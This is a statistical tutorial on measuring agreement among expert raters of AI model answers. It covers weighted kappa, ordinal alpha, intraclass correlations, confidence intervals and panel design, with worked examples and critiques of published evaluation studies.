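| Lai and Tetreault | 1–3 | Poor organization, irrelevant details, difficulty | Not specified |
| SummEval | 1–5 | Sentences that don't build on one another | No, consistency has its own score |
| Maimon and Tsarfaty, sentence by sentence | Reasons, then a final score | Lack of cohesion, consistency or relevance | Yes, if the rater notices |
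| Dubiński and colleagues | 0–100 | Confusion, rambling, broken text | No, except perhaps as a hallucination |

A mean coherence of 90 on the last of these scales means that the text isn't broken, though an editor might not call it well organized.

### Weighted kappa and ordinal alpha

Suppose the two experts on the hypothetical panel rate the coherence of the 100 patient answers from 1 to 5, and neither uses a score below 3:

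| Table D | Expert 2: 3 | Expert 2: 4 | Expert 2: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: 3 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Expert 1: 4 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 40 |
| Expert 1: 5 | 2 | 8 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

The two raters agree exactly on 64 answers, differ by one point on 32 and by two points on four. Ordinary kappa, which treats all 36 disagreements alike, is 0.44.

Weighted kappa assigns each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size. Linear weights use the distance itself, so a two-point gap costs twice as much as a one-point gap. Quadratic weights use the squared distance, so it costs four times as much. The formula is the same for both:

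weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Chance means the same thing here as it does for Cohen's kappa. By chance alone, the experts in Table D would differ by one point on 48% of answers and by two points on 16%.

Linear: 1 − (0.32 × 1 + 0.04 × 2) / (0.48 × 1 + 0.16 × 2) = 1 − 0.40/0.80 = 0.50

Quadratic: 1 − (0.32 × 1 + 0.04 × 4) / (0.48 × 1 + 0.16 × 4) = 1 − 0.48/1.12 = 0.57

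Quadratic weights give the higher value here because the experts rarely had the large disagreements that these weights penalize most. When a paper reports "weighted kappa" without naming the weights, readers can't tell which were used. The choice changes kappa from 0.50 to 0.57 here, and it can make a much larger difference on other data.

Both kinds of weights treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha does not. It measures the distance between two scores by counting the ratings between them in the pooled sample, plus half of the ratings at each of the two scores. The experts in Table D gave 40 threes, 80 fours and 80 fives. The distance from 3 to 4 is therefore 20 + 40 = 60, from 4 to 5 it is 40 + 40 = 80, and from 3 to 5 it is 20 + 80 + 40 = 140. Squaring these distances and comparing observed with expected disagreement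 as before gives an alpha of 0.59.

The drawback is that these distances depend on the sample. If a second batch of answers contains more fours, the same disagreement between a 3 and a 5 will count as a larger distance.

### Forms of the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences in strictness, where one rater scores everything lower, and from error, where raters disagree about particular answers.

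Shrout and Fleiss distinguished three main forms of the intraclass correlation in 1979. The one-way form is for studies in which different raters score different answers, so raters' strictness can't be separated from error. In the two-way random form, the same raters score every answer and are treated as a sample from a larger population. Differences in strictness lower the reliability estimate, because another rater might be stricter or more lenient. The two-way fixed form treats the raters in the study as the only ones who matter and ignores constant differences between them.

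McGraw and Wong later pointed out that this combines two separate choices. Whether raters are random or fixed determines whom the result applies to. Whether strictness counts determines the formula:

ICC for absolute agreement = answers / (answers + strictness + error)

ICC for consistency = answers / (answers + error)

Each word here stands for a variance. In Table D, answers contribute about 0.32, error 0.24, and strictness nothing because the experts have the same average. Both forms come to 0.57, which equals the quadratic weighted kappa. This match is expected, since Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic kappa and the absolute-agreement ICC are nearly the same statistic.

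A paper can also report the ICC for a single rater or for the average of several raters, which is higher because individual errors partly cancel out. Papers often don't make clear which one they used, but sometimes a reader can work it out. Lai and Tetreault report both quadratic weighted kappa and an ICC for simulated pairs of expert raters. The two should nearly match if the ICC describes one rater. If it describes the average of two, it should be close to 2κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the weighted kappa:

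| Texts | Weighted kappa | 2κ/(1 + κ) | Reported ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo forum posts | 0.386 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Clinton emails | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Enron emails | 0.273 | 0.429 | 0.428 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.181 | 0.307 | 0.304 |

The reported ICCs are almost certainly for the average of two raters' ratings, so someone who compared the 0.557 with a single-rater ICC from another paper would think that Lai and Tetreault's experts agreed much more closely than they did.

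### Correlation and a constant offset

If Expert 2 becomes stricter and scores every answer one point lower than in Table D, the experts' opinions about which answers are more coherent do not change.

| Statistic | Table D | Expert 2 one point stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 64% | 16% |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.57 | 0.30 |
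| Ordinal alpha | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so adding or subtracting a constant has no effect on it. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks, doesn't change either. The reason that quadratic kappa does change is easy to see when it is written in terms of the two experts' scores:

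quadratic kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance 1 + variance 2 + (mean 1 − mean 2)²)

In Table D this is 0.64/1.12 = 0.57. The offset adds 1² to the denominator, which gives 0.64/2.12 = 0.30. Ordinal alpha falls further because, like Scott's pi, it pools the two experts' ratings.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), sixteen practicing managers and an automated judge rated a model's advice in ten business scenarios on four scales from 1 to 5. Across 40 pairs of scores, the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.715 with the managers' averages. But the judge's mean was 3.53 and the managers' was 4.58, and only 57.5% of the judge's scores were within one point of the managers' average. Ozturk Birim and colleagues prefer rank correlations because a machine and a human panel are calibrated differently.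 Rank correlation is a reasonable measure when the scores are used to rank advice but, as with the app-screen ratings, not when they are used to discard everything below a fixed score.

An offset can even turn a moderate correlation into a negative alpha. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) compared seven automated judges with human ratings on several benchmarks in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. For the fluency of SummEval's summaries, GPT-4o-mini's scores and the human scores had a correlation of 0.45, a kappa of 0.17 and an alpha of −0.33. From the table above, we would expect this order if the judge used a different part of the scale than the human raters.

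A researcher who reports a correlation should therefore also report each rater's mean. If the means are close, the choice between these statistics matters much less.

### Averaging ordinal scores

Researchers usually summarize coherence ratings with a mean, such as 4.2 out of 5. Strictly speaking, this isn't valid for an ordinal scale, because its numbers only indicate order.

Treating the steps between Likert scores as equal can change which model ranks higher. Suppose Model A gets a 4 on every answer, while Model B gets a 5 on 60% of answers and a 3 on the rest. Model B has the higher mean, 4.2 against 4.0. But if going from 3 to 4 is twice as valuable to a reader as going from 4 to 5, we could assign scores of 3, 4 and 5 the values 0, 2 and 3. Model A then has the higher mean, 2.0 against 1.8.

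Liddell and Kruschke made the best-known case against averaging in *Analyzing Ordinal Data with Metric Models* (2018). They argued that treating ordinal ratings as ordinary numbers can produce false alarms, missed effects, and even inversions, where the group with the lower true mean gets the higher average rating. They recommended the ordered-probit model, which assumes that each rating reflects a normally distributed underlying quality and that thresholds divide this quality into the scale points.

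Mean ratings can rank two groups in the wrong order when one group varies much more than the other. For instance, suppose the thresholds between ratings are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Model A's underlying quality has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and Model B's has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Model B is better on average, but its mean rating is only 4.23, compared with 4.48 for Model A, because the scale caps its best answers at 5 while its worst answers still lower the mean.

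Norman had already taken the opposite view in 2010, arguing that ordinary methods such as t-tests are robust enough for Likert data. Robitzsch (2020), in *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables*, pointed out that the ordinal models also make a questionable assumption, that there is an underlying normal distribution, which nobody observes. This seems like a fair reply. In the example, it isn't obvious that a developer should prefer Model B just because its unobserved mean is higher, when its worst answers are far worse.

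Most rating studies can probably report a mean as long as they show the share of answers at each scale point alongside it. If one model has at least as large a share at or above every scale point, it wins no matter how the steps are spaced. If the distributions cross, as they do for the two models above, the winner depends on how bad a 3 is relative to the other ratings, and the paper should say so.

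Averaging is riskier when researchers use it to create labels. Lai and Tetreault averaged three expert ratings and labelled a text "low" if the mean was at most 1.8, "medium" if it was above 1.8 and at most 2.2, and "high" otherwise. With three raters and a three-point scale, the only possible mean in the middle band is 2. A text that two experts rated medium and one rated low has a mean of 1.67, so it becomes "low" against the majority. A text with one low, one medium and one high rating becomes "medium", as does a text that all three experts rated medium. This probably helps explain why only 17% to 22% of texts got a "medium" label from the experts.

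Choi and colleagues avoid averages by fitting a graded response model, which is closely related to the ordered-probit model and comes from educational testing. The probability that a judge gives answer j a score of at least k is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ_j − b_k)))

where θ_j is the underlying quality of the answer, a is how sharply the judge distinguishes between good and bad answers, and b_k is the threshold for score k. A strict judge has high thresholds, so the model can separate strictness from opinions about particular answers. It needs far more ratings than a small expert study usually has, though, and the quality it estimates is quality as that judge perceives it.

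### Restricted range

Published agreement on coherence ranges from nearly perfect to very weak. Maimon and Tsarfaty's raters reached an ICC of 0.968 when they worked sentence by sentence, while the 16 managers in Ozturk Birim and colleagues' study had a mean pairwise Spearman correlation of only 0.158. However, the managers weren't rating coherence alone. Their closest scale, justification quality, covered both the coherence and the depth of an argument, and the 0.158 isn't specific to that scale.

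One likely cause is restricted range. Reliability coefficients compare the differences between answers with the noise in the ratings, so they fall when the answers are all about equally good, even if the raters are just as careful. If rater error has a variance of 0.3, the ICC is 0.67 when answer quality has a variance of 0.6, but only 0.25 when it has a variance of 0.1. Restricted range affects ordered scales in much the same way that the prevalence effect lowers kappa when one label is rare.

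Table D also illustrates this. If we keep only the 80 answers that Expert 1 rated 4 or 5, exact agreement rises slightly, from 64% to 68%, but quadratic weighted kappa falls from 0.57 to 0.47. The ratings are the same, but without the weaker answers it is harder to see that the experts shared a standard.

The managers' average scores were between 4.45 and 4.66 on all four scales. If a manager used only fours and fives, the ranking of ten scenarios would consist mostly of ties, and one changed score could alter the correlation considerably. Ozturk Birim and colleagues use this restricted range to explain why the judge's correlation with the managers on one scale, actionability, wasn't statistically significant. They attribute the 0.158 to the difficulty of getting consistent absolute scores from experts. This fits poorly because Spearman's correlation ignores absolute levels. Restricted range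 is a more plausible explanation, although real disagreement about the advice would produce the same result, and we can't determine from the average scores how much each contributed.

Restricted range doesn't explain every low agreement figure. Lai and Tetreault's experts labelled the Clinton emails and the Yelp reviews in almost the same proportions, with 51.1% of each rated high, but weighted kappa was 0.250 for the emails and 0.181 for the reviews. Something about the reviews must have made them harder to rate consistently.

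Choi and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. These are the kappas between the seven judges and human raters for coherence:

| Benchmark | What the judges rated | Scale | Kappa with humans | Marginal reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | News summaries | 1–5 | 0.39–0.57 | 0.84–0.94 |
| HelpSteer-2 | Assistant responses | 1–5 | 0.21–0.39 | 0.40–0.68 |
| TopicalChat | Dialogue responses | 3 points | 0.15–0.26 | 0.79–0.86 |

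Marginal reliability is the share of the variance in a judge's estimated quality scores that isn't estimation error. Like an ICC, it falls when answers are alike. We would expect the low values for HelpSteer-2 if most of its responses were about equally coherent. But marginal reliability wasn't low for TopicalChat, where the judges agreed with humans even less. There, the judges and the human raters probably applied different definitions of coherence or set different thresholds between the three scale points.

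The benchmark mattered more than the judge. The weakest judge on SummEval did as well as the best judge on HelpSteer-2, so a judge's kappa of 0.5 for coherence means little without the name of the benchmark.

HelpSteer-2 also shows why it isn't enough for a judge to match the human distribution of scores, since the judge can still give the high scores to the wrong answers. Of all the scales Choi and colleagues tested, its coherence scale had the smallest gap between the judges' and the humans' overall distributions of estimated quality.

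A low agreement coefficient can come from a restricted range of scores or from real disagreement. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to publish the distribution of ratings, the share of rating pairs that match exactly, and the share within one point. If nearly all the scores are 4s and 5s and raters are nearly always within a point of each other, the low coefficient mostly reflects the sample. Real disagreement is more likely if some raters give a 2 where others give a 5.

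### Designing a coherence rating

The simplest improvement is to describe every point on the scale. The prompt used in emergent misalignment research describes only 0, 50 and 100, which is enough to remove broken text but gives a rater no way to choose between 70 and 80. For the patient answers, the descriptions could be:

- 5: Every sentence follows from the ones before it, and a patient could follow the answer in one reading.
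- 4: The order is clear, but one sentence is out of place or repeats another.
- 3: The main advice is clear, but a patient would have to reread parts of the answer to see how they fit together.
- 2: Most sentences make sense individually, but the main advice is hard to find.
- 1: A reader can't tell what the answer recommends.

A five-point scale is probably enough for rating coherence. When Choi and colleagues lengthened TopicalChat's scale from three points to five, the judges' marginal reliability for coherence rose to between 0.90 and 0.95, but seven points didn't consistently raise it further. The judges were all language models, and higher reliability on a longer scale doesn't show that their scores moved closer to human opinion.

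Correctness needs a separate rating from coherence. Raters who notice a dangerous dose in an answer will find it hard to give that answer a 5 on any scale, so the instructions should include an example that is well organized but wrong, with the right score for each scale. Without one, some raters will lower the coherence score for factual errors and others won't, and their scores will look like disagreement about the writing.

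A pilot with about 30 answers would then be enough to test whether the scale works. It helps to include a few answers whose sentences the researcher has shuffled. Coherence researchers have long tested whether their programs can distinguish an original text from a shuffled copy, and the same test works on people. If the experts don't give the shuffled answers lower scores, they aren't rating organization. If nearly all the unshuffled answers get a 4 or a 5, the developer should consider replacing the scale with a single question about whether the answer is understandable, and having the experts spend their time on correctness.

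The pilot also reveals constant offsets, and it is better to recalibrate before the main ratings than to revise them later. Fabbri and colleagues asked SummEval's three experts to re-examine scores that were far from another expert's, and agreement across the four scales rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The revision may well have corrected careless mistakes, but only the 0.41 measures independent agreement. For the same reason, answers that the experts discussed in a pilot should stay out of the final sample.

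## How much a small expert panel can support

In Table A, two experts judged 100 answers and reached a kappa of 0.60. If the developer repeated the study with new answers and new experts, kappa would change for two reasons. The new answers would be a little easier or harder to judge, and the new experts would have different standards and different gaps in their knowledge. A published confidence interval usually accounts only for the choice of answers. With two or three experts, the choice of experts often matters more, and its effect is much harder to estimate.

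### Uncertainty from the choice of answers

A standard error estimates how much a statistic would typically vary from one sample to the next. For kappa, a common approximation is

SE = √( p_o(1 − p_o) / (N(1 − p_e)²) )

where N is the number of answers that both experts rated. Table A gives √(0.16 / (100 × 0.25)) = 0.08. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.16, so the data are compatible with a kappa anywhere from 0.44 to 0.76.

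The margin shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many answers. With the same observed and chance agreement as in Table A, the margins are:

| Answers rated by both experts | 95% margin for kappa |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 250 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |

With 11 answers, the interval would run from 0.13 to 1.07. Kappa can't exceed 1, so the approximation fails here, but the width of the interval still shows that 11 answers establish very little. Samples this small do occur in real studies. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed 449 answers, but only 82 had more than one reviewer, and any two reviewers had between 11 and 22 answers in common. The paper sensibly treats its agreement figures as exploratory.

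For a simple percentage, the Wilson interval works better in small samples because it never goes below 0% or above 100%. *PriorProof* (2026), which proposes an automatic measure of how novel a mathematical proof's technique is, compared the measure with the majority view of three raters. They matched on 11 of 12 standard test pairs, or 91.7%, with a Wilson interval from 64.6% to 98.5%. On 64 more varied pairs they matched 65.6% of the time, which is far below 91.7% but still inside that interval.

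A study can also contain less evidence than its N suggests. The 150 answers in Li and colleagues' study of visual-field questions came from five models answering the same 30 questions. If a question is ambiguous, the raters may well disagree about all five answers to it, so the 150 answers are worth somewhere between 30 and 150 independent items. The standard error should then be calculated with the question, not the answer, as the unit.

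### The bootstrap

The bootstrap gives an interval for kappa without a formula. The researcher draws 100 answers at random from the 100 in the study, putting each one back before the next draw, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. Each answer keeps its expert labels. The researcher computes kappa for the new sample, repeats this a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If several answers share a question, the researcher should draw whole questions with all their answers.

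Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *BADGER*, used 5,000 such samples to evaluate a tool that checks the work of AI assistants for company databases. On 150 queries, the tool's pass or fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.717 with human labels, and the interval ran from 0.600 to 0.822. The approximate formula gives almost the same range, 0.60 to 0.83. Even with 150 queries, the study couldn't distinguish this tool from a simpler version with a kappa of 0.621, since the interval for the difference was −0.066 to 0.257.

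The kappa of 0.717 measures the tool's agreement with the majority vote of three annotators, all from the company that built it, rather than agreement between experts. All 5,000 samples used the same three people's votes. The annotators split two to one on 26 of the 150 queries, and a single different annotator could have reversed the label on any of those. If ten labels that had matched the tool's verdict flipped, kappa would fall to about 0.58, which is outside the interval. That is a pessimistic case, because some flips would go in the tool's favor, but the interval doesn't account for any flips.

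The bootstrap also can't produce an outcome that the original sample lacks. In Table B the experts never rejected the same answer, so no bootstrap sample will contain a joint rejection. The interval for kappa is therefore very narrow, from about −0.16 to −0.06. But suppose that in the long run the experts would both reject 3% of answers and disagree on another 17%. Their long-run kappa would be about 0.16, yet about 1 in 20 samples of 100 answers would contain no joint rejections. When a label is this rare, the number of joint rejections is more informative than any interval for kappa.

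### Uncertainty from the choice of experts

Three experts form three pairs, so a paper can report three kappas. These aren't independent pieces of evidence, because each expert belongs to two pairs, and replacing one expert would change two kappas.

The same is true of differences in severity, meaning how strict each expert is on average. If Expert 1 scores half a point above Expert 2, and Expert 2 scores half a point above Expert 3, then Expert 1 must score a full point above Expert 3. Only two of the three differences are free to vary, so the estimate of the spread between experts has two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of experts. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians label the same answers and averaged 45 pairwise kappas to get 0.612. Ten physicians are a far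 better basis than three experts, but they provide nine degrees of freedom, not 45 separate tests.

If severity is normally distributed among experts, we can calculate how precisely a small panel estimates its spread. Suppose three experts' mean coherence ratings are 3.9, 4.2 and 4.5, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% interval for the standard deviation among all such experts runs from 0.16 to 1.9, about half to six times the estimate. A standard deviation of 1.9 is implausible on a five-point scale, but these data alone don't rule it out.

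| Experts | 95% interval for the spread in severity, as a multiple of the estimate | 95% margin for the average expert's mean rating, if the estimated spread is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 0.11 |

Adding an expert helps most when the panel is small. Increasing the panel from three experts to five halves the margin of error for the mean, but a panel of ten needs about 20 more experts to halve it.

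Resampling the experts as well as the answers doesn't work with a panel of three. Drawing three experts with replacement gives three different people only 22% of the time. In the other draws, at least one expert appears more than once and agrees perfectly with their own ratings, which inflates kappa. A better check is to leave out each expert in turn and report how much the result changes. This shows whether the conclusion depends on one person, though it doesn't give a confidence interval.

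### Partial overlap

Experts are expensive, so researchers often have each one rate only part of the sample. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) had three medical professionals rate 59 of the chatbot's answers from 1 (best) to 3. All three rated 18 answers, two rated 25, and only one rated the other 16. The three pairs of raters had 39, 22 and 18 answers in common.

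For correctness, quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 between pairs and averaged 0.45. Chance could probably produce a range this wide, so it is weak evidence that some of these experts think more alike than others. With two labels and the agreement of Table A, the margin is 0.25 for 39 answers and 0.37 for 18. Weighted kappa on three points will have somewhat different margins, but probably not small enough to rule out chance. For whether an answer suited local conditions, one pair had only eight answers in common.

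The maternal health study found no serious safety problems in 59 answers, with a Wilson interval of 0% to 6.1%. The chatbot could therefore give seriously unsafe advice in one answer out of 20 and still plausibly pass this test. The interval also assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct. An answer counted as a serious problem only if its average rating was at least 2.5. If two experts gave an answer the worst rating and the third gave it the best, the average would be 2.33 and the answer would not count. This may never have happened, but a developer who cares about rare dangerous answers should choose a rule that would catch such a case.

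When each pair of raters labels different items, it is also hard to tell whether a low kappa comes from the raters or the items. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three coders labelled newspaper articles, with a different set of 40 for each pair. The kappas were 0.47 (interval 0.16–0.73), 0.83 (0.62–1.00) and 0.90 (0.74–1.00). The first two coders seem to disagree on 25% of articles, although each nearly always agrees with the third.

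The first two coders could not have disagreed this often if all three had read the same articles. The third coder differed from the first on 7.5% of articles and from the second on 5%. With only two labels, the first two can differ only where one of them differs from the third, which would be at most 12.5% of a shared set. So at least part of their low kappa must come from harder articles or bad luck. The pooled kappa of 0.74 doesn't show any of this. Having all three read the same articles would have settled how much of the low kappa came from the coders themselves.

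### Fixed and random raters

Uncertainty about the experts matters only when the claim extends beyond them. If a hospital's own three clinicians will approve every change to its chatbot, the raters are fixed, in the sense used for the intraclass correlation, and the only uncertainty comes from the answers. If the developer wants to claim that doctors in general would accept the answers, the raters are random, and the interval should allow for other doctors being stricter.

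The margin of error can be much larger when raters are treated as random rather than fixed. If the three experts have mean ratings of 3.9, 4.2 and 4.5, and the average rating per answer has a standard deviation of 0.6 across 100 answers, the overall mean of 4.2 has a margin of about 0.12 with fixed raters. With random raters, the margin is at least 0.75, so the interval runs from about 3.45 to 4.95 at its narrowest.

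Even the wider interval assumes that the researcher drew the experts at random from the population of interest. In practice, researchers recruit colleagues or whoever is available, and three doctors from one department probably agree more than three doctors from different countries would. No formula can correct for this, because the ratings contain no information about experts who didn't take part.

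### The gain from averaging

To calculate how much more reliable an average of several experts' ratings is than one expert's, suppose the variance in ratings has two parts: A, from real differences between answers, and E, from everything specific to a rater. The reliability of one rater is R = A/(A + E). If k raters make independent errors, averaging their ratings leaves A unchanged and divides E by k. The reliability of the average is therefore A/(A + E/k), which we can rewrite as

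R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of several raters' average score from the reliability of a single rater. If one rater has a reliability of 0.40, the average of three has a reliability of 0.67 (1.2/1.8), and the average of five has 0.77 (2.0/2.6). Reaching 0.90 would take 14 raters.

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), four people rated 60 one-sentence interpretations of interview excerpts, with three of the four rating each one. Across the three scales, the intraclass correlation was between 0.49 and 0.55 for a single rater and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the average of three, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. This match isn't independent evidence for the formula, since both sets of figures come from the same variance estimates. But when a paper reports only the averaged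 figure, a reader can use the formula to calculate the single-rater one.

Spearman-Brown assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so it can't account for a bias that they share, such as one from an outdated guideline. In the formula, a shared bias looks like a real difference between answers. Suppose that A is 0.40 and E is 0.60, but 0.10 of A comes from the shared bias and only 0.30 from quality. The table compares the reliability that the researcher would report with the share of variance that reflects quality:

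| Experts averaged | Reported reliability | Share of variance from quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Adding experts still helps, but a researcher who hired a hundred would report almost perfect reliability even though a quarter of the variance came from the experts' shared bias. The researcher can reduce this bias by choosing experts with different training, or detect it by testing the panel on answers whose correctness is known from another source.

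### More answers or more experts

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, extends this reasoning to several sources of error at once. The researcher first estimates how much variance comes from each source, then predicts how precise a different design would be.

For the hypothetical panel, suppose that the answers contribute a variance of 0.40, severity contributes 0.10, and everything else, including disagreements about particular answers, contributes 0.50. If n experts each rate all N answers, then the model's mean score has a sampling variance of

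0.40/N + 0.10/n + 0.50/(N × n)

The middle term doesn't contain N, so rating more answers doesn't reduce it. Three experts who are stricter than average will be as strict on the thousandth answer as on the first.

| Design | Total ratings | Standard error of the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 experts rate all 100 answers | 300 | 0.20 |
| 3 experts rate all 1,000 answers | 3,000 | 0.18 |
| 6 experts rate all 100 answers | 600 | 0.15 |
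| 30 experts rate 10 answers each, 3 per answer | 300 | 0.09 |

Rating ten times as many answers barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the same 300 ratings over 30 experts halves it. But this requires recruiting and training 30 experts, and ten ratings per expert are too few to judge how any one of them performs.

Small panels are much better at comparing two models than at judging how good either one is in absolute terms. If the same experts rate both models, a strict expert lowers both scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same. Experts may still differ in which model they prefer, for instance because one likes short answers and another likes thorough ones. If three experts all prefer Model A, that is reasonable evidence that similar experts would too.

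These calculations depend on variances that researchers seldom know in advance. Most researchers use one to five raters per item, according to *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), but this is a general description of the field, not a count of published expert studies. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forest vs Tree* that the custom of collecting three to five labels seems to come from research on labelling data for machine learning in general, not from research on how to evaluate models.

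*Forest vs Tree* examined how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. It simulated one model whose labels followed the same distribution as human ratings and another with some added noise, then found the smallest number of ratings needed to detect the difference reliably. The best division depended mostly on how the models were scored. With accuracy against the majority label, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five real datasets. With a score that compared the full distribution of labels on each item, 250 to 1,000 ratings in total were enough, but the best designs used 40 to 240 raters per item.

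Some of those designs are hard to take literally. For one dataset of chatbot conversations, the best design used 80 raters per conversation and a total of 500 ratings, which covers only about six conversations. That may be enough in a simulation where all conversations come from one simple distribution, but it is too few to evaluate a real chatbot. For a developer who only needs to know whether most experts would accept an answer, the more useful finding is that extra answers usually help more than extra raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a companion study, also suggests that no single number of ratings suits every dataset. For the same score and amount of noise, the minimum number needed ranged from 200 to 10,000 across seven datasets.

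Both studies treated ratings as independent, as if a new person rated each item. Expert panels violate this assumption badly, since the same few people rate everything. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters. They built artificial datasets in two ways from 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. The first method drew new raters for each conversation. The second drew one set of raters and kept them for every conversation, so a lenient rater stayed lenient throughout. As before, one simulated model matched the human ratings and the other had a share of its labels randomly changed.

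With 30% of labels changed, 5,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference in accuracy whether or not the raters stayed the same, though the p-value was 0.045 when they did and 0.019 when they didn't. With 20% changed, detecting the difference took 25,000 ratings when the raters varied, and even 50,000, the largest budget tested, weren't enough when they stayed the same. For a score based on the average difference between label distributions, keeping the same raters raised the number of ratings needed from 1,000 to 2,500.

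These raters were judging safety, which people see very differently. Experts judging whether a dose is correct should vary less, so the exact budgets don't transfer to expert panels. But an analysis that ignores who gave each rating should still make a result look more certain than it is, because this error follows from the same arithmetic as the severity term above.

### Correlations over a few systems

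Some studies average the ratings for each AI system, then correlate the averages with an automatic score. The sample size for this correlation is the number of systems, no matter how many answers the experts rated.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compared three systems in each of two West African languages, using three raters per language and 50 sentences. It reports that automatic scores correlated perfectly with human ratings for Fongbe but only at 0.5 for Hausa, and concludes that the scores' reliability varies by language. With three systems and no ties, a Spearman correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, and a random ranking gets 1 a sixth of the time and at least 0.5 half of the time.

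With three systems, swapping two neighbors in one ranking is enough to move the correlation between 0.5 and 1. In Fongbe, the human raters clearly preferred Gemini, at 2.20 out of 5, while GPT-4o and Claude were effectively tied at 1.05 and 1.03. The rankings that Adjovi and colleagues print to explain their result put those two in opposite orders, which gives a correlation of 0.5, the same as for Hausa. The discrepancy may arise because the printed automatic scores come from a larger sample of sentences than the human ratings. Either way, the difference between the languages depends on the 0.02-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude. Adjovi and colleagues warn that with three systems the values only indicate agreement between rankings, but they should have given this more weight in their conclusions.

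Five systems are also too few for a precise estimate of how well automated scores track human scores. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the two across five models, with a p-value of 0.28. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 0.97, so the automated scores could agree closely with the human scores or tend to run opposite to them. Han and colleagues also report two correlations of 0.90 with p-values of 0.04, but those p-values come from an approximation that is poor for five models. Of the 120 possible rankings, five give a correlation of at least 0.90 and five give −0.90 or lower, so the exact p-value is 10/120 = 0.08. Both correlations were also among 20 tested.

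With five systems, a rank correlation is significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed. With three or four systems, no result can reach significance. Even 16 models leave a lot of uncertainty. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) correlated one of its scores with six standard benchmarks over 16 models and found an average correlation of 0.51, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.71. A researcher with three systems should report the scores without a correlation.

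### Choosing answers, experts and overlap

The design should start from the claim the developer wants to make. If the claim is only about the experts on the panel, two or three are enough, and most of the budget should go toward more answers. If it is about experts in general, five is a reasonable minimum and ten is much better, and they should come from different institutions.

To select answers, the developer should draw questions at random from real use, and can add cases that are likely to be bad as long as the analysis gives them less weight. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) shows how much the weighting can matter. On 22 questions that all of its experts had labelled, one set of answers covered 24.9 percentage points more of the required content than the other. But questions with a large gap were over-represented among those 22. After the researchers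 weighted the questions to correct for this and combined the experts' labels with an automated judge's, the estimated gap for all 179 questions fell to 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0.

The table of margins gives a first estimate of how many answers to collect, so researchers can check before the study whether their panel can rate that many. For a margin of 0.10 on a kappa like the one in Table A, two experts need to rate the same set of about 250 answers.

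The overlap should include a core of answers that every expert rates, with the rest divided evenly among pairs of experts. Philipp and colleagues used this design with ten physicians. All ten rated answers to the same 200 questions, two rated answers to each of the other 3,600, and the tenth physician stepped in when those two disagreed. The core measures agreement across the whole panel, while the rest covers more material for less money.

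In the original hypothetical study, each expert rated 100 answers. With six experts and the same workload, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Sample 180 answers, each to a different question.
2. Pick 60 of them at random as the core, and have all six experts rate these.
3. Give each of the other 120 to two experts, so that each of the 15 possible pairs gets eight.
4. Mix the core answers in with the others so that the experts can't tell which are which.
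5. Before anyone starts rating, write down the coefficient, the minimum acceptable value, and what happens if the panel falls short.

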